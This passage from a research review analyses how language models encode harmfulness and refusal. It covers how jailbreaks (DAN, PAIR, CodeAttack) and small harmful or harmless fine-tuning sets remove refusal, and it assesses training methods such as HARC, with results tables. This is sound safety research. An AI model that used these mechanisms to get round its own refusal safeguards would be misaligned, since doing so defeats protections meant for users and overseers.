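A simpler explanation for the drop is that the last layers prepare the first word of the reply, so a refused prompt and an answered one must differ there whether or not the harm signal fades. The probes give somewhat better evidence that it does fade. In Qwen3-4B, they detected one type of altered prompt in most early layers but missed it in the final ones. However, other alterations interfered mainly with the middle layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a signal with a probe does not prove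 that the model uses it.

*HARC* adds that different jailbreaks can disrupt different steps. At layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, successful DAN prompts kept a strong harmfulness signal but had a weak refusal signal, which fits a gap between detecting harm and refusing. CodeAttack prompts were weak on both, so the model seems not to have detected the harm at all. PAIR prompts had a weak harmfulness signal but an active refusal signal, and the model answered them anyway. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which the refusal direction alone determines whether the model refuses.

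The harmfulness signal returned for DAN and PAIR during the answer. At the token where the signals peaked for each kind of prompt, their answers looked much like other harmful answers, but the model had already begun to comply. The signal may have returned partly because the hidden states now come from harmful text that the model has written. It also may not last, since Zhang and colleagues' probes became less accurate as harmful answers grew longer.

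### Separation after further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove refusal without jailbreaks, so it is a useful test of whether harmful and benign prompts remain separate in a model's hidden representations after refusal is gone. Two studies from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on up to 100 harmful question-answer pairs. They fitted probes to each original model, froze them and applied them to the fine-tuned version. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of AdvBench requests fell from over 90% to zero after fine-tuning on 100 pairs. Across all fine-tuning set sizes, the frozen probes' AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997.

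Lee and colleagues scored the frozen probes on the same prompts used to fit them, which gave the probes an advantage. On new prompts, AUROC in Llama was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for a classifier that used only words. Harmful and benign prompts were therefore still separable, but by a smaller margin than the first scores suggested. The original thresholds performed poorly, classifying at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of 72 tests across the six models, where guessing gives 50%.

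The earlier comparison with base models showed that alignment added only a few hundredths to the AUROC. Most of the separation comes from pretraining, which helps explain why removing refusal leaves it largely intact. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* similarly reports that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions has little effect on its internal judgement of harmfulness.

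Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They measured separation by dividing the distance between the harmful and benign means by the spread within the two groups. In Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, separation fell from 0.68 to zero, and refusals of harmful prompts fell from 85% to zero.

| | *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* | Hossain and colleagues |
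|---|---|---|
| Models | Six chat models | Three guard models |
| Fine-tuning data | Up to 100 harmful examples | 2,000 harmless examples |
| Layers measured | Four, between 30% and 75% of the way up | Last layer |
| Prompts for measuring separation | 200 harmful, 200 benign | 40 harmful, 40 benign, including repeats |
| Replies afterwards | Harmful answers to 84–98% of requests | Granite Guardian: all incoherent |

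The last row probably matters most. The fine-tuned chat models could still understand and answer requests, which requires hidden states that distinguish one prompt from another. Granite Guardian produced only incoherent text, and the distance between its two group means was zero to two decimal places. That looks like general damage to the model rather than a specific loss of the distinction between harmful and benign prompts. One could test this by checking whether its hidden states still separated two harmless topics.

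The other two guard models fit the first study better. In Llama Guard 3, the separation score fell only from 0.62 to 0.47. In WildGuard, it rose from 0.97 to 1.01, while refusals fell from seven of 20 prompts to one. Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, which suits guard models poorly because they normally output a label such as "unsafe". Even before fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard's replies counted as neither refusal nor compliance.

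Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models are fragile because they concentrate safety information in a few directions. Three models are too few to test this, and only one collapsed. These results and the separation that *DataShield* found after harmless fine-tuning suggest that harmful and benign prompts usually remain distinguishable when refusal disappears, unless the model breaks down altogether.

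### Why the fine-tuned models stop refusing

If the harm signal survives fine-tuning, the later layers might have lost the ability to produce a refusal. Lee and colleagues tested this by copying one layer's hidden states from the original Llama model into the fine-tuned one, throughout the prompt and the answer. Copying at layer 15 restored refusals to between 77% and 91%, while copying at layer 12 left them at 5% or less. Copying hidden states from benign prompts had almost no such effect.

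The layers above 15 had also been fine-tuned, but they still refused when they received the right input. So the fine-tuned middle layers kept enough information for a probe to rank prompts, but no longer in a form that made the later layers refuse. Adding the original refusal direction back at the affected layers restored little refusal in Llama, so the missing input was more than a single direction.

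### What training has to change

A separation loss helps behaviour only if the later layers use the difference it enlarges. Two shifts in the hidden state could widen the separation equally but affect refusal differently. Suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt 12% of the time (log-odds of −2), and its later layers respond only to movement along the refusal direction. If one step along that direction raises the log-odds by 4, the refusal rate rises to 88%. A step of the same length along a harmfulness direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the refusal direction raises the log-odds by only 0.4, and the refusal rate rises to 17%.

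Real models are less extreme. Steering along the harmfulness direction made Zhao and colleagues' models refuse, so later layers respond to that direction, at least when the shift is large enough. A training method may not produce a large enough shift. Haldar and colleagues' correlation between separation and attack success doesn't show whether it does, because they measured separation where the model prepares its reply. Circuit breakers avoid the problem by disrupting harmful answers directly, while ES2 depends on later layers using the extra distance.

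*HARC* tries to close the gap by training both signals together. Let p_harm be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the instruction's last token, and p_ref the cosine between the refusal direction and the hidden state at a template token after it. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the margin. For a benign prompt, it is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref). If m is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a p_harm of 0.6 but a p_ref of 0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4. Training then raises only the refusal signal, which is what a recognised but unrefused prompt needs.

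The results on four jailbreak methods and on XSTest's borderline prompts are promising:

| Training | Llama: attack success | Llama: refusals on XSTest | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Written refusals only | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Circuit breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
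| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

The models are Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. HARC and the training on written refusals used the same prompts, so the data can't explain the difference between them. But HARC also has a term that preserves the model's outputs on benign prompts, which may partly explain its low over-refusal. The RepBend figures need particular caution, because the published RepBend version of Llama 3 complied with 84% of XSTest prompts.

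The formula adds two separate terms without making refusal depend on harmfulness, so a model could satisfy both by learning to raise both signals on familiar harmful prompts. The evidence that the model learned something more general is that jailbreaks absent from training also succeeded less often. This generalization was clearly limited for CodeAttack, which still succeeded 29% of the time against Llama, down from 35%. CodeAttack prompts stayed close to benign ones on both signals.

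*HARC* attributes this to the loss giving almost no gradient when a hidden state is at a right angle to both directions, but the gradient of a cosine is largest there. A more likely reason is that the training prompts had little in common with CodeAttack prompts, so what the model learned didn't generalise to them. Either way, linking recognition to refusal can't help when the model doesn't recognise a prompt as harmful. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was also enough to break the link.

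HARC acted on layers 25 to 28 in Llama, where the two directions had diverged, and hardly changed earlier layers. Its success fits the view that the middle layers already contain a usable harm signal for many prompts and that the weak point comes later. It does not support enlarging separation in the middle layers.

Better separation for known kinds of harm may not extend to new ones. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm more than refusal directions do, and Pace and colleagues found that different kinds of harm have related directions in OLMo rather than a single shared one. Enlarging the harm signal for fraud may therefore do little to separate stalking prompts from benign ones. Strengthening refusal could cover more kinds of harm, but it could also make the model refuse benign prompts.

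An experiment that leaves whole categories of harm out of training, like the one proposed earlier, could measure the harmfulness and refusal signals separately. If only the harmfulness signal rose on the omitted categories, the weak point would be the link between recognizing harm and refusing.
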